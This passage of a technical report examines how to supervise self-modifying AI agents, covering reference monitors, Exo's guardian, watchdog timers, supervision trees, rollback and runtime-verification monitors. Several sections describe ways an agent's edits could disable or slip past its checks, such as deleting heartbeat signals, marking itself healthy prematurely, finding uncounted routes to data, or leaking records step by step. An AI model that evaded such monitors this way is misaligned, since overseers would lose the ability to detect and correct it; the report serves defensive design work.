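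The panel based its plan on the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The list can be a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing they might use, and the permitted actions in the cells. In the outage agent's row, the cell for its diagnostic tools would contain "read, write and run", while the cells for the service logs and the record of past actions would contain only "read".

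Anderson set three conditions for a mechanism that does this job:

- It must be tamper-proof. If a program can alter it, its decisions are worthless.
- It must always run. Any program that can bypass it becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same conditions.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in every case.

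GCOS III, a large operating system of the time, failed these conditions. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the operating system suspended this limit while it worked on a user's behalf, so the check did not always run. The whole operating system could not serve as the mechanism either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken through its protections. Such break-in tests can reveal flaws, but Anderson did not accept them as proof of safety, because the security of a system remains unknown after an unsuccessful attempt. Similarly, a month in which the outage agent stays within its limits is weak evidence that it could not leave them.

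A boundary against accidents still needs care, because a self-modifying agent can write and run any program it likes, the same ability that worried the panel about malicious users. An agent that fails by accident isn't looking for a gap, so one that takes a determined search to find may do no harm. But a gap that the agent can reach in its ordinary work will, as with the outage agent's accidental write access to the alert rules.

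A reference monitor controls access but doesn't check the quality of an agent's changes. It would let the outage agent install the faulty loader, because the agent has permission to write its own tools. A supervisor for a self-modifying agent also has to decide which new version of the agent may run.

### Exo's protected layer

Krentsel and colleagues modeled Exo on an operating system, which separates a protected core, the kernel, from ordinary programs. They drew particularly on the exokernel, a 1995 design in which the kernel protects the machine's resources but lets programs decide how to use them. Exo likewise protects as little as it can and leaves the rest to the agent.

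The protected layer holds the history of what the agent did, including the cost of each model call; a store that keeps old versions of memories, skills and other saved work; the credentials; the sandbox interface; and a guardian. The guardian is an admission gate that decides whether a proposed self-modification takes effect. An editable program called the executor contains everything else, including tools, prompts, memory retrieval, and the procedure for deciding when and how to improve. For example, the protected history keeps every message, but the executor selects which ones the model reads. The starting executor has about 1,000 lines of code, and the core runtime, which includes the protected mechanisms, has about 20,000.

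The executor's source code is in the sandbox, where the agent can edit it. To put an edit into effect, the agent asks the guardian, which runs independently of the executor, for a replacement. The guardian builds the new version and activates it if it passes the test. Otherwise, it leaves the old version in place. After a successful replacement, the agent continues the same task with its history and sandbox intact.

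### The storage and replacement contracts

Krentsel and colleagues give the rules as formulas. They describe the system at step t by three components:

sₜ = (dₜ, eₜ, πₜ)

Here dₜ is the durable data, which includes history, memory and saved work. The environment, eₜ, consists of the files, installed software and running processes in the sandbox, and πₜ identifies the active executor and its configuration. At each step the executor chooses an operation aₜ, and a protected mechanism K applies it to produce the next state:

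sₜ₊₁ = K(sₜ, aₜ)

The storage contract says that history can only grow. If H(d) stands for the history within the data d, then:

H(dₜ) ≼ H(dₜ₊₁)

The symbol ≼ means that the sequence on the right begins with the one on the left. If the history has 40 entries at one step, then at the next step it starts with the same 40 entries in the same order, followed by any new ones. Memory and saved work may change, but each update must keep the earlier versions.

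This contract would let someone restore the outage agent's notes after the clean-up script overwrote them, if the notes were in the versioned store. If the agent kept them as ordinary files in the sandbox, they would be part of the environment, and only an earlier snapshot of the sandbox could bring them back. Anyone who builds such a layer therefore has to check where the agent keeps what it has learned.

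The replacement contract covers the executor. For a candidate π′, the guardian G returns 1 to accept or 0 to reject:

πₜ₊₁ = π′ if G(sₜ, π′) = 1

πₜ₊₁ = πₜ otherwise

The guardian has to be outside the executor because a candidate can contain anything, including code that crashes immediately. The guardian also receives the current state sₜ in the formula, so its decision can depend on the history and the environment.

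### The proof and its limits

Krentsel and colleagues prove by induction that no sequence of edits can erase the protected record. The proof takes five steps:

1. Assume that the record is intact at the start.
2. Suppose that it is still intact after t steps.
3. Any operation that affects protected state has to go through K, and K permits only operations that keep the history and the earlier versions.
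4. The record is therefore intact after step t + 1, even if that step replaced the executor.
5. Since the record is intact at the start and each step preserves it, it stays intact for any finite number of steps.

The proof doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its edits, so it holds whether the agent is clumsy or skilled. A similar argument applies to the guardian. If the first executor has some property, and the guardian accepts only candidates that have it, then every executor has the property when installed. An executor could still lose the property later, for example if a file it relies on changes.

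Each assumption matters in practice. If the agent can write directly to the storage or has an administrator's power to delete, some operations bypass K and step 3 fails. Krentsel and colleagues report this problem in Exo's development configuration, where the agent has broad write access and nothing enforces the boundary. The architecture's guarantee would not hold for an operator who put that configuration into service. The assumptions also match two of Anderson's conditions, that K must always run and that the agent must not be able to tamper with it. Anderson's condition on size is harder to meet. A person can read 20,000 lines, but the proof covers only the rules, not the code that implements them.

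The default guardian applies a weak test. It checks only that the candidate's source code builds into a program that can be started. The outage agent's faulty loader would pass, because its code is well formed and fails only when it runs. Krentsel and colleagues acknowledge that a successful build does not guarantee that the candidate works correctly or is an improvement, and they suggest adding a language-model review or a trial run in a copy of the environment.

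Preserving the record also does not restart a stuck agent. Once the outage agent had installed the faulty loader, the history would show when the replacement happened and the old version would still exist, but the agent would have no working tool to request it. Krentsel and colleagues say that recovery from a hung executor requires an independent authority that can stop it and activate a fallback, which is the job of a watchdog. They add that restoring the executor or the sandbox does not reverse effects on the outside world. Storing credentials outside the sandbox also does not ensure that the model never sees them, because a tool with permission to read them could pass them on.

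### What self-editing gained

Krentsel and colleagues measured whether an agent works more cheaply when it can rewrite its harness in this way. On three sets of graded tasks, they compared Exo with a version that started with the same harness but could not edit it. In an online role-playing game, they compared Exo with Codex and Pi, two agents with their own harnesses.

| Task | Measure | Comparison | Exo |
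|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in everyday applications | Model cost per unseen task | $0.359 | $0.141 |
| Faults in running services | Model cost per unseen incident | $0.892 | $0.584 |
| Programming issues | Model cost per issue, including learning | $0.507 | $0.436 |
| Making a suit of armour in the game | Model cost to finish | $3.90 (Codex), $3.41 (Pi) | $2.99 |
| Completing quests in the game | Model cost per quest point | $0.24 (Codex), $0.21 (Pi) | $0.28 |

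The gains are in cost rather than correctness. Both versions passed 96.9% of the unseen tasks on the everyday applications and solved all the programming issues. On the everyday applications, the total cost, including learning, fell from $57.36 to $32.70. The quests, where the work did not repeat, are the exception. The armour figures come from a single run per agent, so they are weaker evidence than the graded tasks.

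These comparisons show the value of self-editing, but they don't test the boundary, because every version of the agent that edited itself had the protected layer. The case for that layer still rests on the design argument and the proof.

### How much to protect

Exo's designers want the protected part to be as small as possible. They expect models to get better at designing their own harnesses, and they do not want fixed human choices to hold the models back. They cite Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general methods that exploit growing computing power eventually overtake methods built on human expertise. If this view is taken to its limit, the model controls the whole harness, including how it improves itself, except for the mechanisms that keep change safe.

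Zhang and colleagues reach a similar position in *Hyperagents* with a different argument. A fixed procedure for improvement can find only the improvements its design allows. Adding a second procedure to improve the first moves the limit up one level, because the second then needs a third to improve it, and so on without end. Their meta agent avoids this regress because it can modify itself.

They tested this on predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and on designing rewards for a simulated robot. Each method ran five times, for 100 rounds each time, and the table gives the median score on tasks that the programs had not seen.

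| Method of improvement | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program, no improvement | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Fixed meta agent | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Editable meta agent | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The program initially scored zero on paper review because it could not yet produce answers in the required format, so the gain is exaggerated. The difference between the editable meta agent and the hand-adapted system was not statistically significant. Making the procedure editable therefore replaced human engineers' work on these tasks, but the experiment does not show that it improved on that work.

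Zhang and colleagues measured how well the skill of improving agents carried over to grading mathematics. They held a meta agent fixed while it produced up to k new task agents from a starting one, and defined imp@k as the rise in test score from the starting agent to the best new one. The original meta agent had an imp@50 of 0, while one that had evolved on the two earlier subjects reached 0.620 from the same starting point. That experience may mainly make improvement faster. When whole programs evolved on mathematics for 200 rounds, those with previous experience reached 0.640 and those without it reached 0.610, a difference that was not statistically significant.

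Some of the improvements were forms of self-supervision. In one case, the program's notes recorded that a change to how it reviewed papers had gone too far. The program now accepted 94% of papers, and its accuracy had fallen from 61% to 52%. The next version tightened the criteria for rejection. The program could detect this mistake because the scores came from an evaluation that it could not edit. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) cautions that benchmark gains in systems like these do not by themselves establish safety, generality or improvement on other kinds of task.

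The opposing side wants judgement to be structurally separate from the system it governs. Goujon (2026), in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, applies this to every action an agent takes on its own, whereas Exo's guardian rules only on new versions of the executor. Goujon's principle for a company's computer systems is that "intelligence proposes but never acts without validation". One layer proposes an action, another decides whether to allow it, and a third issues the authorisation. An enforcement point then verifies the authorisation before the action is carried out. The guarantee holds only if every route to an action has a correct enforcement point, the authorisation keys are intact, and the action carried out is identical to the one verified. The book is a conceptual preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and none of its figures are measurements.

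In practice the two sides are closer than their principles suggest, because both keep the final judgement outside the agent's control. Krentsel and colleagues would let the agent propose new tests for the guardian, but any change to what the guardian accepts would need independent authorisation. Zhang and colleagues say that the fixed scoring in *Hyperagents* made their experiments safer and more stable, although they also see it as a limit to overcome. They report preliminary work on letting the program choose which versions to build on, and they name letting it control the evaluation as a further step, where the two sides would differ in practice.

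The earlier arithmetic gives a reason not to let the agent modify the check. If a bad edit to the improvement procedure doubles the share of faulty edits from 1% to 2%, an independent check that misses 10% of them still lets only 0.2% through. If a bad edit disables the check instead, the full 1% gets through. The improvement procedure would have to produce ten times as many faulty edits to do the same damage, and the check would detect the increase. An agent can therefore safely have much more freedom to change how it proposes edits than to change how they are judged.

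Sawaf would not accept Exo's separation as sufficient. He argues that the layer judging an AI company's system must come from, and answer to, someone other than the system's operator, just as an auditor on a company's payroll, however brilliant, cannot provide an independent audit. By that standard, the shop's engineers could not supervise their own outage agent. The requirement addresses a different shared cause, an owner who relaxes the check to keep the agent in service. When wrong diagnoses harm the owner, as they do the shop, technical separation deals with most of the risk. Organisational separation matters more when the operator benefits from a lenient check and other people suffer the harm.

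### Whether an outsider can see enough

An outside judge may lack necessary information. The agent has read the logs, tried other solutions and made its edit to fix a particular problem, while an outsider may see only the edit. The ToolSelf experiment described earlier supports this worry, because accuracy fell when a separate copy of the model had only a request and a few summaries to work from. In the battery experiment, the separate adviser could read the history of designs and their results, and its advice helped. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but the results suggest that accuracy fell in ToolSelf because the copy had too little information, not because it was separate.

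Sawaf replies to this objection that a supervisor can have access and still be independent. Financial auditors and bank supervisors come from outside and still examine internal records. He proposes a judging layer between an AI system and its users that would see every input and output before it took effect. He leaves the technical design to a later paper and reports no experiment. Exo offers a more concrete version, in which the guardian is allowed to inspect the protected history and the sandbox. The default guardian barely uses this access, so its weakness is the test it applies rather than a lack of access.

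The more often faulty edits disable the agent's own check, the more an outside check can miss and still do as well. Suppose again that the agent's own check misses 10% of faulty edits when it works. If half of all faulty edits disable it, it misses 55% of them in total, so an outside check does as well if it misses no more than that. If only 2% disable it, the limit for the outside check falls to about 12%. The objection is therefore strongest for edits that cannot affect the agent's own check, such as a new diagnostic program that nothing else uses. For these, the agent's own tests may well be more accurate. An operator can also use both checks. If half of the faulty edits disable the inside check, and an outside check independently misses 30%, about 0.17% of all edits are faulty and get past both, compared with 0.55% for the inside check alone.

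Even with full access, an outsider can read what the agent did, but not its reasons for an edit if it never recorded them. There may also be too much to read. Exo has handled about five million messages in production, and Zhang and colleagues warn that self-modifying systems could change faster than people can audit them. A language model could read more, but a guardian that uses one to judge code and long histories is no longer small enough for the complete analysis that Anderson required.

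Engineers can avoid this conflict by separating enforcement from judgement, as Goujon's architecture does. Only a small program has permission to start a new executor, and it starts one only when it receives a valid approval. A larger judge, also outside the agent's reach, decides whether to give that approval and can be as complicated as the decision requires. The old harness keeps running if the judge crashes, because no approval arrives, but the small program will install a bad harness if the judge approves it.

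## How does a watchdog recover an agent that has crashed or hung?

A watchdog is the part of a supervisor that acts when the agent stops responding or making progress, and it does not have to diagnose the fault. For example, the outage agent's faulty tool loader left it with no tool for making the repair. A watchdog would only have to detect that no tool had run for some minutes, stop the agent, and start a working version.

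The idea of a watchdog comes from machines that are hard to restart by hand, such as spacecraft and the small computers inside cars. Engineers have made many mistakes with watchdogs there, most of which have a counterpart in AI agents.

### The watchdog timer

The usual device is a timer that restarts a computer unless the computer's software keeps postponing the restart. *Proper Watchdog Timer Use* (2014) compares it to asking a teenager on a date to call home every couple of hours. It works in five steps:

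1. A counter starts at a set value, say five minutes, and counts down.
2. Whenever healthy software finishes a round of work, it sends a signal that puts the counter back to five minutes.
3. If the software crashes or hangs, the signals stop and the counter reaches zero.
4. The watchdog puts anything dangerous into a safe state, for example by switching off a motor.
5. It restarts the computer, or leaves it off until someone has examined it.

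According to Ganssle's *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems*, a computer on the lunar probe Clementine locked up in May 1994, probably after a software crash, and left one or more thrusters firing. The designers had written a time limit to stop runaway thrusters, but it was part of the software that hung. The computer also had a hardware watchdog, which the team had left unused over the objections of the lead software designer. Controllers on Earth sent software resets for 20 minutes, without effect. A hardware reset restored contact, but by then the fuel was almost gone and the probe could not go on to its next target, an asteroid. The software team later wished they had used the watchdog, though they thought a simple one might have missed this failure.

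The safe state has to hold no matter what the faulty program does next. Ganssle once watched a steel-mill gauge that measured thickness with gamma rays. When its software crashed, the watchdog closed a lead shutter over the radioactive source, but the crashed program was still running and reopened the shutter. The outage agent is easier to make safe because it can only read the shop's services. Its watchdog should stop the main process and every subagent, since any subagent left running would keep spending money. It should also send new alerts straight to an engineer until the agent is running again.

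### What should reset the timer

A watchdog can detect a hang only if the hang stops the signal that resets the watchdog. *Top two mistakes with watchdog timers* (2010) describes a common error. The watchdog acts after 250 milliseconds without a signal, so the programmer sets a hardware clock to interrupt the processor every 200 milliseconds and send one. These interrupts can continue while the main program is stuck, so the signal shows only that the clock still works.

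The equivalent in an AI agent is a background thread, which runs alongside the rest of the program and sends an "alive" signal every ten seconds. If the faulty loader had left the process running without working tools, the thread would have kept sending the signal and the watchdog would never have acted.

*Proper Watchdog Timer Use* therefore requires every regular task to report before the timer resets. Monitoring a single task is not enough, even if it has the lowest priority, because it may run more often when the important tasks have stopped and no longer compete with it for the processor. Tasks should report only that they have finished and leave the timing to the watchdog. Ganssle's version keeps a count for each task. A checking program reads the counts at regular intervals and resets the timer only if each one is between its minimum and maximum. These limits come from running the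 product's full test suite for a day or a week.

A self-modifying agent may be able to change the code that sends the signal, because that code may be in the harness. While tidying its control loop, the outage agent might delete the signal, which would cause needless restarts, or move it into a background thread, which would make the watchdog useless. The record of past actions is a better source because a separate program writes it. The watchdog can reset its timer whenever that record shows a tool has returned a result.

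Even so, a simple timer detects only a missing signal, while a windowed timer also treats a signal that comes too early as an error. Ganssle considers this useful because a crashed program that still does anything will probably run too fast or too slowly. If the outage agent's tools normally take between two seconds and five minutes, a result every tenth of a second suggests that the agent is looping through calls that fail immediately. In Compliance Magazine's *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems* describes a watchdog that can count early and late signals and tolerate a few of them, but forces a restart when errors accumulate or the signals stop.

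Question-and-answer watchdogs also test whether the software still works correctly. The watchdog sends a number, and the processor must transform it in a prescribed way and return the result in time. A series of such questions can check that the right pieces of code run in the right order. For the outage agent, the watchdog could put a random number in a file and ask the agent to return double that number. The faulty loader would prevent the agent from opening the file. Each question requires a call to the model, so an operator might ask one every hour and rely on the record of past actions between questions.

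The watchdog must also survive the fault it is meant to detect. An article in In Compliance Magazine recommends a separate chip with its own clock and reliable power. A watchdog program on the same computer will catch a hung agent but may fail along with the operating system. An agent's watchdog needs at least a different account from the agent's and its own copy of any code it uses, and preferably a different machine.

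### The command-loss timer

A spacecraft that otherwise works can still be lost if its receiver fails and commands no longer reach it. An ordinary watchdog would not react, because the software on board keeps running. NASA's *Onboard Systems* describes a second timer for this case, the command-loss timer. Every command from Earth resets it to a fixed value, such as a week. If it reaches zero, the spacecraft responds as if its receiving equipment has a fault, for example by switching to the spare hardware.

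Here the timer is on board and the reset comes from outside the machine. The same arrangement suits an agent that runs on a remote computer, because its supervisor cannot order it to stop if the connection fails. A small program on the remote computer, outside the agent's adaptation scope, could stop the agent after an hour without contact. However, silence does not always mean that something has failed. A week in which the controllers happened to send nothing would trigger the same response from the spacecraft as a broken receiver, so they have to send commands regularly.

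Last-resort protection can require very little code. NASA spacecraft have "safing" routines, which shut down or reconfigure equipment to prevent damage. Most of these routines are in ordinary memory so that engineers can update them during the mission, but a minimal set is usually in read-only memory, where a runaway program cannot alter it. On the Magellan spacecraft, this set took up one kilobyte.

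### How long to wait

The time limit determines how quickly the watchdog detects a hang. *Proper Watchdog Timer Use* gives the example of a task that should run every 5 milliseconds under a timer of 800 milliseconds. The task would be 795 milliseconds late before the timer expired. The article recommends a limit slightly above the period of the slowest task that reports to the watchdog.

That advice is harder to follow for an AI agent because its steps vary so much in length. A call to the model may take seconds and a search through old logs several minutes. Suppose the outage agent takes 2,000 steps a day and 0.1% of its healthy steps last longer than five minutes. With a five-minute limit, the watchdog will restart a healthy agent 2,000 × 0.001 = 2 times a day.

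A longer limit prevents most of these restarts but leaves a real hang undetected for longer. Let n be the number of steps a day, p the share of healthy steps that exceed the limit, c the minutes of work that a needless restart destroys, h the number of real hangs a day, and T the limit in minutes. If every hang lasts for the full limit, the loss in minutes a day is:

n × p × c + h × T

In the table, a needless restart wastes four minutes and the agent really hangs once every ten days. These figures and the shares of long steps are invented.

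| Limit | Healthy steps over the limit | Needless restarts a day | Minutes lost to them a day | Minutes lost to real hangs a day | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.1% | 2 | 8 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| 15 minutes | 0.01% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 60 minutes | 0.001% | 0.02 | 0.1 | 6 | 6.1 |

The middle limit is best under these assumptions. If the agent hung every day instead, the totals would be 13, 15.8 and about 60 minutes, and the shortest limit would be best. An agent that keeps editing its own harness may well hang more often than a fixed program, so an operator should count the hangs before choosing a limit.

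Some steps are always long, but the calculation treats long steps as random. If a search through a month of logs takes seven minutes, a five-minute limit will stop it every time, and an agent that retries the search after each restart will never finish. Setting a separate limit for each kind of step solves this problem, much as Ganssle sets a separate range for each task.

### Supervision trees

Restarting everything is wasteful when an agent has a dozen subagents and only one has crashed. Erlang, a programming language for systems that must stay available, has a more selective method. Cassar (2015), in *Towards Runtime Adaptation of Actor Systems*, explains that these systems are made of actors, which are independent components that have their own memory and communicate by messages. When an actor crashes, the process in charge of it can restart it, restore an earlier version, or stop other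 actors that the crash may have affected. Erlang calls this process a "supervisor", although it does only the watchdog's part of what a supervisor does in this report. One Erlang supervisor can be in charge of others, so they form a tree.

Erlang's *Supervisor Behaviour*, a chapter of the language's documentation, describes three main restart strategies:

- "One for one" restarts only the process that ended.
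- "One for all" stops and restarts every process under the same supervisor.
- "Rest for one" restarts the process that ended and all those that started after it.

The outage agent's log readers work independently, so "one for one" suits them. Suppose instead that a collector gathers the logs, an index sorts them, and the readers search the index. If the index crashes, "rest for one" restarts the index and the readers but leaves the collector running. The programmer also chooses whether to restart a process that ends normally, which should not happen to a log reader that has finished its work.

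Restarting cannot fix a persistent fault, so an Erlang supervisor limits the number of restarts within a set period. The default is one restart in five seconds. When failures exceed the limit, the supervisor stops all its processes and then itself. The supervisor above it either restarts that whole branch of the tree or shuts down too. Each higher level can therefore try to clear the error by restarting a larger part of the system.

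A restart limit's effect depends on both the number of restarts and the time window. Ten restarts in 60 seconds and one in six seconds allow the same long-run rate, but only the first allows several restarts in quick succession. A limit of ten restarts in one second would let a process crash ten times a second forever. Nested limits multiply, so if two levels allow ten restarts each, a crashing process at the bottom restarts 100 times before the top level gives up.

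The default limit of one restart in five seconds suits programs that fail within moments. An AI agent that keeps hanging under a five-minute watchdog restarts at most once every five minutes, so it would never exceed that limit and would keep restarting indefinitely. With a limit of three restarts an hour, the fourth hang would trigger escalation, after 20 minutes. Two nested limits of ten restarts, with periods long enough for the limits to take effect, would allow 100 restarts and waste more than eight hours.

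Each step of escalation also has to change something, because restarting the outage agent loads the same faulty loader from disk each time. Ganssle mentions a digital camera with this kind of fault. Switching it off in a certain mode wrote bad data to its permanent memory, and it would not switch on again. The outage agent's supervisor could first restart the failed log reader, then the whole agent, then an earlier version of the harness, and finally stop and call an engineer. An article in the magazine Embedded Systems Programming likewise suggests giving up after a fixed number of restarts, because broken hardware could otherwise cause endless resets.

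Someone should check the restart count even when the restarts succeed. Ganssle describes a product that customers found slow because its processor was crashing up to several thousand times a second. The watchdog restored it so quickly that the delay was the only visible symptom.

### Wactorz

In *Wactorz*, Kasnesis, Toumanidis and colleagues (2026) apply Erlang's approach to agents that run code written by a language model. Wactorz is an open-source system for homes, laboratories and factories, where an agent may have to watch a camera or a power meter for months. When a user asks for something in ordinary language, a planning agent writes a Python program for it, which then runs as a new agent. Because a language model wrote the code, the designers treat faults as normal, whereas *Proper Watchdog Timer Use* treats every timeout in a finished product as a failure that should be investigated.

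Before new code runs in Wactorz, a checker rejects some dangerous operations, such as deleting files, and another program corrects the mistake that models make most often. Kasnesis and colleagues warn that the checker is not a sandbox, because it can block only the operations it detects. If an agent fails repeatedly while running, Wactorz sends its code and the error message to a model, installs the corrected code, and saves it for later restarts. The system around the agent makes this repair, so the repair does not depend on tools that the agent may have broken.

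Only the crashed agent restarts, and it reloads its saved data. If it keeps crashing, the delay before each restart grows to minutes and eventually to an hour. Erlang's supervisors would eventually give up, but Kasnesis and colleagues prefer to keep trying because many crashes come from the temporary failure of something the agent depends on, and a retired agent would stay down until someone noticed. The exception is code that Python cannot compile into a runnable program. It would fail the same way every time, so Wactorz reports it to the user and does not restart it. Wactorz also saves a list of all the agents it has created. Without this list, a restart higher up in the system could lose them, as happens in Erlang to processes that a program adds while running.

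The evidence is one demonstration, in which the user asked for an agent that counts how often a camera detects a person and divides by zero once the count reaches ten. After the agent failed three times in four seconds, a model rewrote its code, and the count continued through 11 and 12 while a lamp controlled by another agent kept working. The demonstration, which also moved the counter to another computer, took less than four minutes and $0.13 of model use. Kasnesis and colleagues did not measure how often repairs succeed across different models and faults, so their conclusion that this kind of supervision makes model-written code safe enough to run unattended goes well beyond their results.

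The repaired program in the demonstration no longer did the division, which the user had deliberately asked for. In the paper's words, "A repair restores liveness, not intent." Similarly, a model that repaired the outage agent's loader by skipping every tool that has no time limit would get the agent running again, but with most of its tools missing.

In the basic setup, the watchdog is poorly isolated from the agents it restarts. It runs in the same process as the agents on its machine, with the same privileges, so a fault that froze the process would stop the watchdog along with the agents. The designers recommend running model-written code on a separate computer or in an isolated container.

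### Trial activation

A broken version doesn't need to be repaired if the last working one is still available. With trial activation, the system automatically returns to the old version unless the new one proves healthy within a set time.

Makers of small devices use this method because a bad update can leave a device unable to start. *Boot Loader* describes MCUboot, a program that starts such devices and can install an update as a test. Unless the new software marks itself as "OK" while it runs, MCUboot restores the old software at the next start. Phones can keep two complete copies of their system software, as the Android Open Source Project's *A/B (seamless) system updates* explains. The running system normally leaves the second copy alone, so a failed update cannot damage it. In an older guide from the same project, a new copy gets a limited number of attempts to start before the phone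 returns to one that has already worked. Linux computers can count failed starts in a similar way, according to systemd's *Automatic Boot Assessment*.

For the outage agent, the supervisor would save a copy of the current harness where the agent cannot change it, start the new one, and allow it perhaps ten minutes to pass a short test. The test might require the agent to open a file, run a diagnostic on an old log, and start and stop one subagent. The faulty loader would fail when the agent tried to open the file. The supervisor would then restore the old loader without anyone having to find the mistake.

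In MCUboot, the new software marks itself as healthy. An agent that can edit its own start-up code might do this before it has loaded any tools, so the supervisor should use the test results to decide whether the agent is healthy. Wactorz has a similar safeguard for moving an agent to another computer. The original computer keeps its copy until the new computer confirms that the agent has started. If no confirmation arrives, the agent resumes on the original computer.

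A short trial misses faults that appear late. The script that overwrites notes about the same service might run only on Sundays, after the new version has passed its trial. The supervisor should therefore keep several earlier versions, because the most recent one to pass may already contain the fault.

### What rollback can restore

Returning to the last working version sounds like a single operation, but code, memory and environment each need their own saved copy.

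| Restored part | What comes back in the outage agent | What may remain wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Code | The previous tool loader | Notes that a faulty script has overwritten |
| Memory | The notes as they were before the script ran | Useful notes from after that date are missing |
| Environment | Files, installed software and settings in the sandbox | Anything the agent changed outside the sandbox |

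Restoring only one part of the agent can create a new fault. For example, if the new harness had converted the notes to a different format, the old harness might not be able to read them. The supervisor would then need to restore notes saved at the same time as the code, or convert the current notes back. Restoring memory also erases what the agent knew about the failure, so it may repeat the edit that caused it. An append-only history like Exo's keeps a record of the failed attempt, which the supervisor can show to the restored agent.

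Whether an agent should keep its memory across a restart depends on where the fault lies. The Wactorz counter was useful only if it kept its total. If the fault is in the memory, as with the recalled camera, reloading that memory brings the failure back.

None of these operations undoes the agent's effects on the outside world. Rollback replaces the current state with a saved copy, and the supervisor has copies only of what it controls. Suppose the outage agent emails an engineer that last night's deployment caused the fault. Restoring the agent to its state before the email does not remove the message from the engineer's inbox, and the engineer may already have withdrawn the deployment. Similarly, rolling back the software that made a payment does not change the bank's records. A refund would be a second payment, which someone has to request and the recipient may refuse. Clementine's hardware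 reset restored communication but could not recover the fuel the spacecraft had already used.

Rollback can make outside effects worse by causing the agent to repeat them. If an agent makes a payment and crashes before recording it, the restarted agent may pay again. To prevent this, the supervisor can record each payment under a unique number before sending it, and the bank can reject a second request with the same number. After a crash, the supervisor can ask the bank whether the payment went through. If nobody can check or reverse an action afterwards, the only protection is to decide beforehand whether to allow it.

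### An agent that is active and wrong

Recovery depends on the failure interrupting the agent's work or changing its timing. Ganssle points out that a basic watchdog shows that code is running and a windowed watchdog shows that its timing is roughly right, but neither detects a program working with corrupt data unless the corruption disturbs its execution. Question-and-answer checks catch some of these cases, but only in the operations they test.

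The watchdog would not detect the fault in the outage agent whose tools use different time zones. The tools return results at a normal pace, the agent can double any number the watchdog sends, and a new version with this fault would pass the ten-minute trial. Restarting the agent would not help either, because it would come back with the same fault and keep blaming the wrong deployments.

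## How can a monitor judge a system that keeps changing?

Detecting a fault like the mismatched time zones requires a monitor, the part of a supervisor that judges whether the agent's behaviour is acceptable. The simplest monitor compares the agent with a description of how it normally works. An engineer might list the outage agent's tools and its usual number of subagents, and set the monitor to raise an alarm at anything else. If the agent merges two tools and renames a third a week later, the monitor will raise alarms even when the agent is working well, and it will have no rule for a mistake made through the merged tool.

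A monitor that learns normal behaviour from examples still has trouble when the agent changes. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, trained a monitor on healthy runs of an agent built on one small model, then moved it to an agent with the same tasks and tools but a different model. It raised alarms on 75% of the new agent's healthy runs and was barely better than chance at ranking failed runs above healthy ones. Retraining it on the new agent's healthy runs fixed most of this. A self-modifying agent keeps its model but can change its tools, and Dubey lists the set of tools among the conditions that must stay the same. Retraining after every edit is also risky, because the monitor will learn any new fault as normal unless someone first confirms that the recent runs were healthy.

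### Structure, steps and effects

A monitor can check the agent's internal structure, the record of its steps, or its effects on the outside world. Effects include everything that leaves the agent, such as queries to the shop's databases, messages to engineers and charges for using the model.

| What the monitor checks | Example rule for the outage agent | Change that makes the rule misleading | Earliest detection |
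|---|---|---|---|
| Internal structure | Only the log reader may open logs | The agent writes a better log reader under a new name | Before the changed part runs |
| Record of steps | The agent runs its deployment lister before each diagnosis | A new tool does the same work | While the agent works |
| Effects | The log store receives at most 200 queries a minute | The agent gains a route to the logs that nobody counts | When the effect occurs, or later |

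Rules about an agent's effects survive a change of tools better than rules about the tools themselves, because they refer to things the agent has not changed. For example, a log store counts the queries it receives, whichever tool sends them, and the agent cannot edit that count. A limit of 200 queries therefore still works after the agent renames its log reader or divides the work among twelve subagents.

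A monitor that watches an agent's behavior detects problems later than one that checks its code. If the agent writes a tool that starts 500 log readers at once, a code check could reject the tool before its first run, whereas the query count rises only when the log store is already under strain. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, describe an agent that reads customer records, saves some in a working file, and emails the file to someone outside the company. Each step looks acceptable by itself, but together they leak data. One monitor they tested raised an alarm only when the agent used a risky tool, which was often too late.

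A supervisor can gain time by holding an agent's output before it reaches anyone. Suppose the outage agent's diagnoses go through a mail program that the agent cannot edit. The program could check the times in the shop's own databases and reject any diagnosis that blames a deployment made after the fault began. That rule would catch the time-zone fault without any information about the agent's tools, but it would not catch a diagnosis that blames the wrong deployment from before the fault.

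### Runtime verification

Engineers have a precise way to state and check such rules, called runtime verification. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes, describes a monitor that follows a stream of events and compares it with a stated property. After each event, the monitor gives one of three verdicts:

- Satisfied, if the property holds however the events continue.
- Violated, if no continuation could make it hold.
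- Undecided, if both outcomes are still possible.

A monitor's verdict can change only while it is undecided. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) explains that once a stream has satisfied or violated the specification, nothing later in the stream changes the verdict.

A useful property is that the outage agent must query the deployment database about an incident before it sends a diagnosis. Logicians write this as ¬d W q, meaning that the diagnosis d does not occur unless the query q has occurred first. The table follows one incident. Before the incident, the agent had replaced its deployment lister with a tool that collects several kinds of evidence in one call.

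| Event | Verdict when the database reports queries | Verdict when the monitor looks for the old tool's name |
|---|---|---|
| An alert reports that checkout is failing | Undecided | Undecided |
| The agent reads the checkout logs | Undecided | Undecided |
| The new tool queries the deployment database | Satisfied | Undecided |
| The agent sends its diagnosis | Satisfied | Violated |

The property is the same in both columns, but the violation in the last column is a false alarm. A monitor can also miss a real violation. If the agent edited the old lister to return a saved copy of yesterday's deployments, a monitor that looks for the tool's name would report "satisfied" even though the agent had not queried the database.

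A monitor can never reach a verdict on some sensible properties. Take "Every alert eventually receives a diagnosis". The monitor can't declare it violated, because a missing diagnosis may still come, and can't declare it satisfied while further alerts are possible. Adding a time limit of, say, 30 minutes makes a violation detectable, much as a watchdog's timeout makes a hang detectable.

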